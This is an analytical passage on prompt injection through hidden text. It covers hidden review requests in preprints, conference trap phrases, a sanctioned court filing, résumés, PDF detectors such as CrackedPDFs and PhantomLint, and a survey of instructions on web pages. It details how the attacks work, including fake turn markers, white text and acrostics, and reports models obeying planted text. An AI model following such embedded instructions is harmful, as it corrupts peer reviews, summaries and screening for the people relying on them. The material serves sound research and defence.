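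Because colour and size can matter, the blank image should at least have the same dimensions as the image it is compared with. An unrelated photograph is a useful second control. When Li and colleagues asked harmless questions, their models refused an average of 2.6% without an image, 4.6% with a blank one and about 14% with an unrelated harmless photograph. Some of those refusals may be complaints that the photograph is irrelevant to the question, but a tester using only a blank control would attribute all of them to the photograph's content.

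## Hidden text in papers sent to AI reviewers

Researchers have hidden requests for good reviews in their manuscripts, and refusal training offers little protection because such requests are harmless in themselves. In some experiments, hidden text controlled a model's ratings almost completely, and in others it made no difference. The effect depends largely on how the software reads the PDF and whether the text looks like part of the reviewer's request. Conference organisers have also begun hiding instructions in papers to catch reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews.

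### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) made the practice widely known. Its reporters found hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science. The authors used white text or extremely small type to ask AI reviewers to write a positive review, leave out weaknesses or recommend acceptance.

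In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers with them. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to list. The same searches found none on four other preprint sites. But 18 is a minimum, because the searches miss unusual wording and because authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit for review, then delete it before posting the paper publicly.

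Authors who spoke to reporters disagreed about whether the hidden text was acceptable. A KAIST professor told Nikkei Asia that it was inappropriate and that the paper, due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers from using AI to evaluate papers, so by the second professor's account the hidden text was meant to catch reviewers who broke that rule.

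Lin replies that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a completely different paper. The instructions in the 18 papers consistently favoured their authors. Many were also nearly identical, so authors probably copied them from one another. Lin therefore classes hiding such instructions as a questionable research practice, a category that doesn't require proof of what each author intended.

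The trap defence also has a practical problem, because hidden instructions to praise a paper could hardly have identified a lazy reviewer, though they could have punished one by spoiling the review. A trap has to leave a recognisable trace in the review, and praise isn't one, since human reviewers praise papers too and chatbots often do so without any hidden instruction.

### Whether the text reaches the model

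A hidden instruction can only work if it survives the conversion of the PDF into the model's input. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested this by placing an instruction above a paper's title in ordinary black, white or tiny text. He checked the text that stand-alone tools produced from the PDF, and he asked chatbots a question about the uploaded PDF that they could answer only if they had received the instruction.

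| How the PDF was read | Black text | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's website | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Gemini's website | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| PyMuPDF, a text extractor | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mistral OCR, given an image of the page | Kept | Lost | Lost |

Tools that read the PDF's source kept the invisible text, while OCR on an image of the page ignored it. The two Mistral rows show that a product's name does not reliably indicate which method it uses. Mistral OCR kept the hidden text when it received the PDF itself, so an organisation that adds "OCR" to its system may still be passing invisible text to the model.

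Keuper infers that Gemini's website works from images of the pages. However, *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a word from text hidden in a PDF appeared there, and it correctly answered yes. The two papers hid text in different ways, and Google may also have changed how Gemini reads files. A reviewer still can't count on Gemini to miss hidden text.

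Switching parsers may not help either. Collu and colleagues also tried ChatPDF, which reads PDFs with its own software before sending the content to OpenAI's models. Their hidden text changed its answers in 17 of 18 trials. Giving a model only OCR of the page images would remove most invisible text, but OCR makes mistakes and loses some of what the figures and layout convey. OCR would also preserve visible instructions, like the note in the invoice's logo.

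### Whether the model follows it

Keuper then measured how much an instruction that reaches the model changes its review. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with a system message stating that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Each paper came with no added instruction, an instruction to give high scores, or an instruction to give low scores. The table shows the share of ratings at "borderline accept" or better for seven of the models. For human reviewers, the share was 43%.

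| Model | No added instruction | Asked for high scores | Asked for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Most of these models recommended nearly every paper even without the requests for high scores, so those requests are a weak test of them. Requests for low scores are a better test, although no author would make them. Adding one or two sentences that asked for low scores cut the share of papers Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended from 94% to zero.

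Three open models, Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, hardly reacted to the hidden instructions, though they don't seem to have detected anything suspicious. They were also bad at following the legitimate instructions. In 56–70% of their reviews, they gave a rating that doesn't exist on the conference's form, such as 4. Keuper speculates that models become easier to manipulate as they get better at following instructions precisely. Instruction-source training is supposed to prevent this.

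But this experiment doesn't show whether such training works. For this part of the study, Keuper put the instruction directly before the paper's text in the user's message rather than hiding it in a PDF, so the model had no clear sign that it came from anyone but the reviewer. Under a rule such as OpenAI's, following it would be correct. The results therefore show how strongly an instruction affects a model that treats it as the reviewer's own, and they probably overstate how often models follow text that is recognisably part of a document.

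### High scores without any hidden text

Collu and colleagues tested one of the instructions from the arXiv preprints under more realistic conditions. They added the instruction in white text to two papers that ICLR had rejected, uploaded the PDFs to ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o for a review with a rating out of 10. They did this five times for each paper, with and without the hidden text.

Without the hidden text, GPT-4o gave the two rejected papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8.0. With it, the averages were 8.7 and 8.0. An author who had tried only the version with hidden text would have seen high ratings and could easily have concluded that the trick worked. GPT-4o also kept listing weaknesses, although the hidden text instructed it not to. When the researchers asked about the hidden instruction, its reply confirmed that the instruction was there, so the model had received the text but hadn't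 followed it.

A larger test with five instructions from the preprints and four review requests also found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. The ratings started high but still had room to rise, since other hidden text pushed them close to 10. These tests are too narrow to support the team's conclusion that the instructions in the preprints did not meaningfully affect peer review. The team tested these instructions on one model and two papers, and nobody knows which models the real reviewers used.

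After much trial and error, the researchers then wrote their own instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers. One instruction raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.9 to 9.8, and another raised it to 9.0. The researchers worded these instructions as preferences that fit a request for a review, whereas many of those in the preprints told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They also added text imitating the markers that separate a user's message from other content.

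In one of the other attacks, hidden text told the model to use look-alike characters in its review. On two papers, this worked 90% and 95% of the time with the fake markers, but only 0% and 5% without them. A different attack, meant to distract GPT-4o from writing a review, worked 80% and 93% of the time even without them. The markers aren't always necessary, but they seem to make the model more likely to mistake the author's words for the reviewer's. Keuper's experiment created the same confusion by putting the instruction in the user's message.

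Results also varied by model. On two papers, the more effective of the two instructions raised the average rating from 6.4 to 9.4 for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, but only from 7.2 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collu and colleagues had to guess which markers Gemini would recognise, so the smaller effect may be due to a poor guess rather than better protection.

### The reviewer's request matters too

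GPT-5-mini was much harder to manipulate in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which used it to review 1,441 papers from two conferences. The researchers told it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. With this setup, general hidden instructions to be positive raised the ratings only modestly and left the lists of strengths and weaknesses largely intact, but hidden instructions aimed at specific parts of the review had a substantial effect.

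The same model's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100% in Keuper's experiment. The stricter request probably helped, since it gave the model a reason to reject the author's instruction as contrary to what the reviewer wanted. Lin likewise found that hidden instructions had no effect when the request explicitly called for negative or critical comments. But the two experiments with GPT-5-mini also differed in how they inserted the instruction, so comparing them can't show how much of the protection came from the request.

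Hidden text can also make an AI reviewer miss real problems. *Invisible Text Injection*, a May 2025 experiment on medical peer review, tested three commercial models with several versions of a manuscript and three ways of asking for a review. The hidden text raised the acceptance rate to nearly 100% and made the models significantly worse at detecting scientific flaws, so an editor who ignored the recommendation and used only the list of flaws would still have been misled.

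In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested both authors' and organisers' uses of hidden text in 5,600 trials on conference papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had the most influence.

The journal version, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, has higher success rates. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, the researchers ran 100 papers through both chatbots with five kinds of hidden instruction in three positions, and repeated each run five times. The article gives 42,000 outputs, but the design it describes would produce only 15,000, so it probably leaves out part of the design. Instructions to review the paper favourably, to refuse the task or to direct the reviewer to an outside web page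 each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. An instruction to mark the review with look-alike characters succeeded 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini.

The success rate for favourable reviews is the hardest of these to interpret, since a chatbot may well have praised the paper anyway. The refusals, links and altered characters are better evidence that the chatbot followed the hidden text, because an ordinary review wouldn't contain them.

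### Conferences plant their own instructions

Organisers can use the same weakness to detect chatbot-written reviews, as ICML did on a large scale in 2026. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned all use of language models, and others to one that let a model help them understand papers and polish their reviews. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable.

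*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any model that read it to include two specific phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

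The organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. Each ICML submission must have a nominated reviewer, and reviewers who fail in this duty can have their own papers rejected. The organisers rejected 497 papers on these grounds, about 2% of all submissions.

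Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, so coincidence is very unlikely to explain any of the 795. But the phrases show only that the reviewer used a language model at some point, not how much of the judgement came from it.

The method must have missed some violations. In the organisers' own tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could also rewrite the text or remove the instruction, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. The 1% therefore consists mainly of people who pasted in a chatbot's answer without much care, and gives little indication of how many reviewers used a model more discreetly.

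ICML's instructions left a trace that organisers could check and, unlike those in the 2025 preprints, did nothing for the authors. The choice of trace matters. When Collu and colleagues told GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem, it complied in only 35% of reviews. It almost never did so for one paper with no theoretical content, where the theorem would have looked out of place. A phrase that fits any review avoids this problem, but a human reviewer is also more likely to write it by chance. ICML dealt with that by using two randomly chosen phrases.

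The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) adopted a similar method later in 2026 and met more resistance, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight papers, converted one of the PDFs to a Word document and saw the hidden text. He assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the practice online. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who don't ask about it won't get that advice.

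Auer also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. The method may be both popular with authors and insulting to reviewers who follow the rules.

The method also depends on a flaw that developers are trying to fix. A model that treated everything in an uploaded paper as information would ignore hidden instructions from organisers as well as from authors. As developers get better at instruction-source training, fewer chatbot reviews will contain the telltale phrases, and a conference could wrongly conclude that fewer of its reviewers are using chatbots.

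Other venues have relied more on disclosure or on running the models themselves. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. Keuper notes that it also explicitly forbids authors to plant manipulative instructions. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every paper an AI review without scores, alongside the human reviews, at its 2026 conference. If a venue runs the model, authors can be sure that a model will read their paper, which makes hidden text more tempting. But the venue can also choose how the model reads the PDF and screen each file for hidden text first, which it can't do when a reviewer secretly uses a chatbot.

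### A court filing and 196,682 résumés

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit scattered tiny white text through a motion, instructing any AI model that processed it to agree with him. Search Engine Journal reports that the judge noticed unusual amounts of white space while reading the filings on paper, and sanctioned him in August. The man called the text an "audit" of whether the court used AI, much as the Waseda professor called his hidden text a check on reviewers. The judge held that the attempt was improper even though it failed.

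Job applicants use hidden text too. Mohan Zhang and co-authors analysed 196,682 résumés collected by a recruitment company and found hidden text intended to influence AI screening in about 1% of them, as Search Engine Journal also reports. In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden text consisted only of keywords meant to make the applicant look like a better match, so explicit hidden commands appeared in at most about one résumé in a thousand. Teaching a model to ignore commands from third parties would do little about the keywords, because the model has to treat a résumé's contents as information about the applicant.

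## Detecting hidden instructions in PDFs

An organisation that controls how its model reads PDFs can also check each file for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Researchers have tried two methods. One combines the extracted words with details of how the file draws them, and the other compares the extracted words with what OCR can read on the displayed page. Both did well in the researchers' tests, but those tests were probably easier than real use. Neither method finds instructions inside pictures.

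### What plain text leaves out

Converting a PDF to plain text keeps the characters but usually discards their position, size, colour and visibility. The white note on the invoice becomes an ordinary line about the firm's anniversary, perhaps just after the total.

The extracted characters may not match the visible ones. As Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, the part of a PDF that draws a letter's shape is independent of the part that tells software which letter it is. This helps with search and accessibility, but it also lets an author make a page where people read one word and an extractor returns another. Liu and Ming catalogued 25 ways the two can differ. Only 11 involve hidden text, and the others replace, reorder or garble visible text.

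Hidden text in PDFs is often legitimate. *Invisible Ink*, a presentation for the PDF Association (Wermelinger, 2025), lists accessibility features and scanned documents with OCR among the ordinary sources of invisible content. A searchable scan, for example, usually has an invisible copy of its words behind the page image. A useful detector therefore needs evidence both that a passage is hidden and that it is an instruction.

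### CrackedPDFs and its harmless counterparts

In July 2026, Thienpreecha and Subramanian published CrackedPDFs, a collection of 29,322 PDFs for testing detectors of hidden instructions. Of these, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction and 19,548 are harmless. The instructions include attempts to leak data, misuse tools and steer a summary. They made the PDFs from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, which a program generated from 14 templates.

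Many of the harmless files were made from the same source document as a file with an instruction. Editing a PDF leaves traces, so without these matched files a detector could score well just by recognising the researchers' editing software. The researchers also kept all versions of a source document together in either the training data or the test data, so that a detector couldn't be trained on one version of an invoice and tested on another.

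The test set has 2,919 files, 973 of them with hidden instructions. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | What it receives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost | Structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, a small text classifier from Meta, was not trained on this collection. The researchers trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and XGBoost, on features such as the amount of white, tiny or off-page text. The hybrid detector combines such features with the extracted words, after some telltale markers were removed.

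The hybrid detector's score follows from its counts. It found 971 of the hidden instructions, missed 2 and raised 78 false alarms. Recall is the share of files with instructions that it flagged, 971/973 = 0.998. Precision is the share of flagged files that really had instructions, 971/(971 + 78) = 0.926. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 1,942 / (1,942 + 2 + 78) = 0.960

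The 78 false alarms are 4% of the harmless files in the test. That rate could be a problem where hidden instructions are rare. If one file in a thousand contained an instruction, a detector with this rate would raise about 40 false alarms for each instruction it found.

However, nearly all of the false alarms seem to come from the matched counterparts. In a separate comparison of the 973 files with instructions and their 973 counterparts, the detector classified 95.9% correctly, so it made 79 or 80 errors. If the threshold was the same, two of these errors were the missed instructions, and at least 77 were false alarms on counterparts. The detector would then have flagged about 8% of the counterparts and at most one of the other harmless files. Its false-alarm rate in an office would depend on how many ordinary documents resemble the counterparts, which the paper doesn't describe in detail.

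The detector also gave the file with the instruction a higher score than its harmless counterpart in all 973 pairs, which suggests that it detects something specific to the instructions. But a real screening system has to judge each file against a fixed threshold, without a counterpart for comparison, and some of the harmless files still scored above that threshold.

### Why a perfect score didn't count

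The word-frequency classifier gives each word a weight based on how common it is in a file and how rare it is in the whole collection. It made no mistakes on the test set, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result. They had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker to check that the instruction was in the file. The words that most influenced the classifier included pieces of this marker and other artificial phrases. A classifier can get a perfect score by detecting the marker, but real attackers have no reason to include it.

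Splitting the data by source document could not prevent this, because the same wrapper appeared in both the training and test files. The researchers also retrained detectors on randomly assigned labels, and the hybrid detector's F1 fell to 0.500, as it should if the labels mean nothing. This check can't expose the problem either, because a wrapper that appears only in files with instructions is a real pattern in the correctly labelled data.

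The researchers removed the known markers from the text given to the hybrid detector, and their audit found none left. Adding the text to structural features raised F1 from 0.651 to 0.960. But the researchers report no result for a text-only classifier trained on the cleaned text, so it is unclear how much the structural features added to the text. The cleaned text could also contain subtler patterns, since the harmless wording came from a fixed bank of snippets.

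To test the detector on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers left whole families of hiding methods out of its training. It did well on several of them but failed on acrostics, which spell out a message with selected letters of other text. It ranked the file with the instruction above its counterpart without one in only 42.4% of acrostic pairs, which is worse than guessing. On another family, which uses microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would follow any of these instructions, and many models might not detect an acrostic at all.

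### Why PromptGuard missed so much

PromptGuard's recall was 0.252, so it found about 245 of the 973 hidden instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian present this as a sign of what a filter loses when it receives only flattened text, but the extracted text still contained the hidden words. A better text classifier might have recognised them as instructions without knowing that they were hidden.

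PromptGuard's errors are also consistent with a weak classifier. As Murray argued, a filter that can't distinguish hidden from visible instructions should raise false alarms on documents that openly quote commands. PromptGuard instead missed three-quarters of the instructions and raised only about 40 false alarms on the 1,946 harmless files, judging by its F1 score. Knowing which text was hidden could still have helped with mild instructions, such as a request for a favourable summary, which look suspicious mainly because somebody hid them. It should help less with commands to leak data.

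The version of PromptGuard that the researchers ran may explain much of its result on CrackedPDFs. The paper cites two versions but doesn't say which one they used. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the first version caught 21.2% of English-language attacks at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while a second version of the same size caught 97.5%. The 21.2% is close to the result on CrackedPDFs, although Meta tested text prompts, which have no PDF structure to lose.

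Even the newer version performs inconsistently. Mozilla.ai's page on *Prompt Guard* lists a recall of 0.973 on one public collection of text attacks but an F1 of only 0.235 on another text collection.

Another problem is that detectors can miss hidden instructions in long documents. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page gives the model's limit as 512 tokens and recommends splitting longer text into segments. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't say whether they did this. If they didn't, the end of some pages may never have reached the classifier. A hidden sentence may also be harder to detect among harmless ones. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests prompt injection in long texts, found that most detectors missed more attacks as the segments got longer. No detector it tested balanced misses and false alarms well at any length. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports the same weakness in another small classifier,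 which caught only 18.1% of harmful instructions that came after long, harmless-looking paragraphs.

PromptGuard's score is therefore poor evidence that losing the structure caused the misses. A fairer test would run the same classifier on each hidden instruction alone, on the full page text, and on the full text with every hidden passage labeled. Misses on the isolated instructions would show that the classifier was too weak, while misses only on the full page would show that the surrounding text was the problem. Only an improvement from the labels would show how much the lost structure mattered.

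### Comparing the page with its text layer

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, doesn't need training on particular ways of hiding text. It divides a document into small blocks and compares them by meaning with ten stock phrases typical of hidden prompts, so close paraphrases also match. It compares a block's text with OCR of the same area only if the block looks suspicious, and raises an alarm only if the words that OCR missed overlap with the suspicious phrase.

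Checking a small area matters because the same phrase may appear visibly elsewhere on the page, and a wider check could mistake that copy for the hidden one. Running OCR only on suspicious blocks saves time and prevents many false alarms, because an equation that OCR misreads would look like hidden text.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents in three groups:

| Documents | Number | Result |
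|---|---|---|
| Artificial PDFs and web pages with hidden prompts | 26 | Detected all 26 |
| Real documents with prompts | 119 | Detected all 113 hidden prompts and flagged none of the 6 visible ones |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | Flagged 3, all false alarms |

The false-alarm rate on the conference papers was about 0.09%. In two of the three false alarms, OCR had failed on non-English characters, and in the third it had trouble reading a deliberately small font.

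The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the sample favours prompts that PhantomLint can recognise. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases typical of hidden prompts, and several of those phrases are also on the tool's own list. The same request in unusual words might get past the phrase check, and the tool would then never run OCR on the block containing it. Hidden keywords like those applicants add to résumés would probably get past the check too, because they don't resemble instructions.

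Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before publication. PhantomLint may also have missed some, and Murray wouldn't have known because he inspected only the three papers it flagged.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. That is fast enough for a conference with weeks to review its submissions, but slow for a chatbot whose user is waiting for a summary.

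### Faster checks

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in a PDF without displaying its pages. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while OCR on the displayed pages took more than 20 seconds on the same machine. Among 4,722 public academic papers, it flagged 0.11% for possible hidden text but 6.81% for fonts that make the extracted characters unreliable. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font warnings and found them all harmless, mostly caused by common typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block them.

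The scanner's rules caught all 25 kinds of divergence in the catalogue, but Liu and Ming had written the rules for those same cases. The scanner caught five of seven samples from an independent toolkit, and the two it missed used methods outside the catalogue.

Another approach is to give the model only what a person would see. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) did this for Office documents with a tool called Prism. Prism uses the file's own display rules to determine which text is visible and how numbers appear, and passes only that to the model. It removes hidden text whether or not it is an instruction, so it also removes hidden keywords and false statements. This is useful for Office files because hidden text is common in them. Li found it in 7% of 1,000 ordinary Word documents.

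Prism recovered the visible content of all 28 additional test documents that Li made, in about half a millisecond per file. When Li used it to check another extractor's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. When a layout depends on the viewing software, the display rules aren't enough, so Prism has to display the document and have a VLM read it, which takes about 12 seconds. In one test, the fast check also missed text too small for a person to read.

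A simpler way to avoid hidden text is to send the model only images of the pages, but the system has to do this every time. Liu and Ming found that none of the 25 kinds of divergence they tested worked on Gemini's web chat in PDFs of 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked, probably because the service had switched to text extraction to save money. The service did not warn users of the change.

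### An instruction drawn in a picture

Suppose the furniture supplier deletes the white note and leaves only the one in the logo. The PDF now contains a command to place an image but no text commands for the note, so the hybrid detector would have neither the note's words nor any unusual text formatting to check. Thienpreecha and Subramanian exclude scanned documents and attacks that rely on OCR from their claims.

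PhantomLint would also miss the note, because it searches only the text layer for suspicious phrases and so would never run OCR on the logo.

If the supplier instead typed the note in ordinary black letters, PhantomLint would not flag it, because OCR would find the same words that the tool extracted from the PDF. Murray intended this, since he wanted to find text that people can't see. This design makes sense when somebody reads the page before acting on the model's answer. But if an assistant processes hundreds of invoices that nobody opens, a visible instruction can do as much harm as a hidden one.

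An organisation could run OCR on every page and pass the text to a filter such as PromptGuard. This would make some instructions in images detectable, provided OCR can read the lettering, but the filter could still miss them, as PromptGuard missed most of the instructions in CrackedPDFs. Some developers use filters that take images directly. These filters don't need OCR, but they still have to determine whether the words are an instruction and whether their author has the authority to give it.

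## Instructions for machines in web pages

Web pages also contain instructions for AI models, mostly in places that visitors never see. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and a few thousand additional server records, and confirmed 15,387 such instructions. Many came from site owners trying to keep out scrapers, programs that copy content from websites. In tests, models that summarised the pages seldom followed the instructions, but did so more often when given a page as plain text than when given its markup.

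### Riedl's profile page

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine began using a language model to answer questions based on the web pages it found. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, added a line of white text on a white background to his academic profile, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison (2023) reports in *Prompt injection* that Bing then described him that way when asked about him.

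This became a popular example of indirect prompt injection, but it probably wasn't the first on a web page. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and by 1 March they had shown that hidden text on a page could make Bing's chatbot try to get a visitor's personal information. These were demonstrations by researchers, and they didn't show how many ordinary websites contained such text or why anyone would put it there.

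### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari's team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. Most of the phrases were variations on a few patterns, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

The search found 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped the matches by similar wording and placement, then inspected examples in context. They counted a match only if it worked as an instruction to a machine and wasn't a quotation or an explanation. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages.

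Common Crawl misses servers that no other page links to. The team therefore also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers, and confirmed another 3,312 instructions. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

In Common Crawl, about one in 124,000 addresses and one in 87,000 hosts contained an instruction. The team retrieved only matching pages from the other two services, so those results can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

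There are probably far fewer than 15,387 people behind the instructions. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and five of the ten most common came from only one or two hosts each. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the survey, and almost always once per host. This uniformity suggests a single operator or piece of software.

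Among the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

### Where a page keeps words out of sight

When a browser requests a page, the server's reply starts with response headers, which are lines of technical information for the browser. The page's HTML follows. Some of the HTML is content for display, and some is information for other software. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in all of these places:

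| Location | Ordinary use | Instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | Technical details, such as the type of file | 7,887 |
| Structured data | Facts for search engines, such as a product's price | 1,996 |
| Comments | Developers' notes in the code | 675 |
| Metadata | Titles and descriptions for search results and link previews | 221 |
| Page elements | The paragraphs, boxes and links that make up the page | 4,608 |

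A browser doesn't display the first four as part of the page. Together they contained 10,779 of the instructions, or 70%.

Response headers contained about half of the total. Site owners can add their own headers, and most of these had names that addressed AI systems. The team counted every match in a header as a real instruction, which is reasonable because headers rarely contain ordinary prose. But these instructions can affect a model only if the software passes the headers to it, and a tool that gives the model just the page's text or HTML does not.

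The other 4,608 instructions were in page elements, which a browser displays unless the page's styling hides them, in much the same ways that text can be hidden in a PDF. In January 2026, the researchers loaded the pages in a browser to check, and classified 2,703 of the instructions as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and the pages for the remaining 86 wouldn't load. The visible ones make up 8% of the instructions that the researchers could still check, and it's unknown how many of the missing ones were visible.

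The count of concealed instructions may be somewhat too high. The researchers treated text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text, but people can read plenty of pale grey text below this limit. Many of the instructions met several of the criteria for concealment, so the error may be small, and it doesn't affect the 70%.

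Visible instructions were much more common in the data from *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. The article gives only percentages, and its data come from the company's own monitoring, so the two samples are hard to compare. The article opens with a visible instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. If Unit 42's figure is typical of the pages that AI tools visit, a filter that detects only hidden text would miss more than a third of the instructions.

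### Scrapers, job applicants and search engines

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than 15,387:

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
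| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtaining secrets | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify the second and third purposes as defensive and disruption as offensive. Most disruptive instructions tell the model to produce garbage, such as random numbers. But many of these seem to have been defensive too, because at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts surveyed had both disruptive and protective instructions (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). An owner who forbids scrapers to copy a page and also tells them to output random numbers is probably trying to make the scraped data useless.

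Instructions that expose automated visitors work like the hidden phrases ICML planted in submissions. An employer can tell any AI that reads a job advertisement to include a certain phrase in the application, then check applications for that phrase. Other site owners tell the model to visit an address that a person would have no reason to open. Job applicants use the same method against employers, although the survey found only 48 instructions promoting a candidate.

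In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that sites hosted for others, such as job postings. Only 2% were in comments and other user contributions, so strangers rarely planted instructions on other people's sites.

For the person using an AI assistant, an owner's defence has the same effect as an attack: someone who asks for a summary gets random numbers instead, whatever the owner's reason. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the text of a page has no authority, so the model should ignore the command. But a model that simply ignores a notice forbidding reuse doesn't pass on the owner's wishes to the scraper's operator. Khodayari and colleagues argue that owners need a better machine-readable way to state such preferences. The existing convention, a file called robots.txt, has little effect on AI tools that don't respect it.

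Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI visitors. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Google found few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. However, the number of instructions it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

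Unit 42 describes a more determined attempt from December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 instructions, hidden in various ways, telling an AI ad-review system to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real review system.

### 5,200 summaries

To test whether models follow these instructions, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different ones at random and took one page containing each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read all the responses to check whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had pointed it out.

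The plain-text format was the page's HTML with the tags removed. The HTML format kept the tags, comments and metadata, and the raw response also included the headers. The fourth format, called a snapshot, is a text outline of the displayed page rather than a picture of it. It preserves some of the page's structure, such as which parts a user can interact with.

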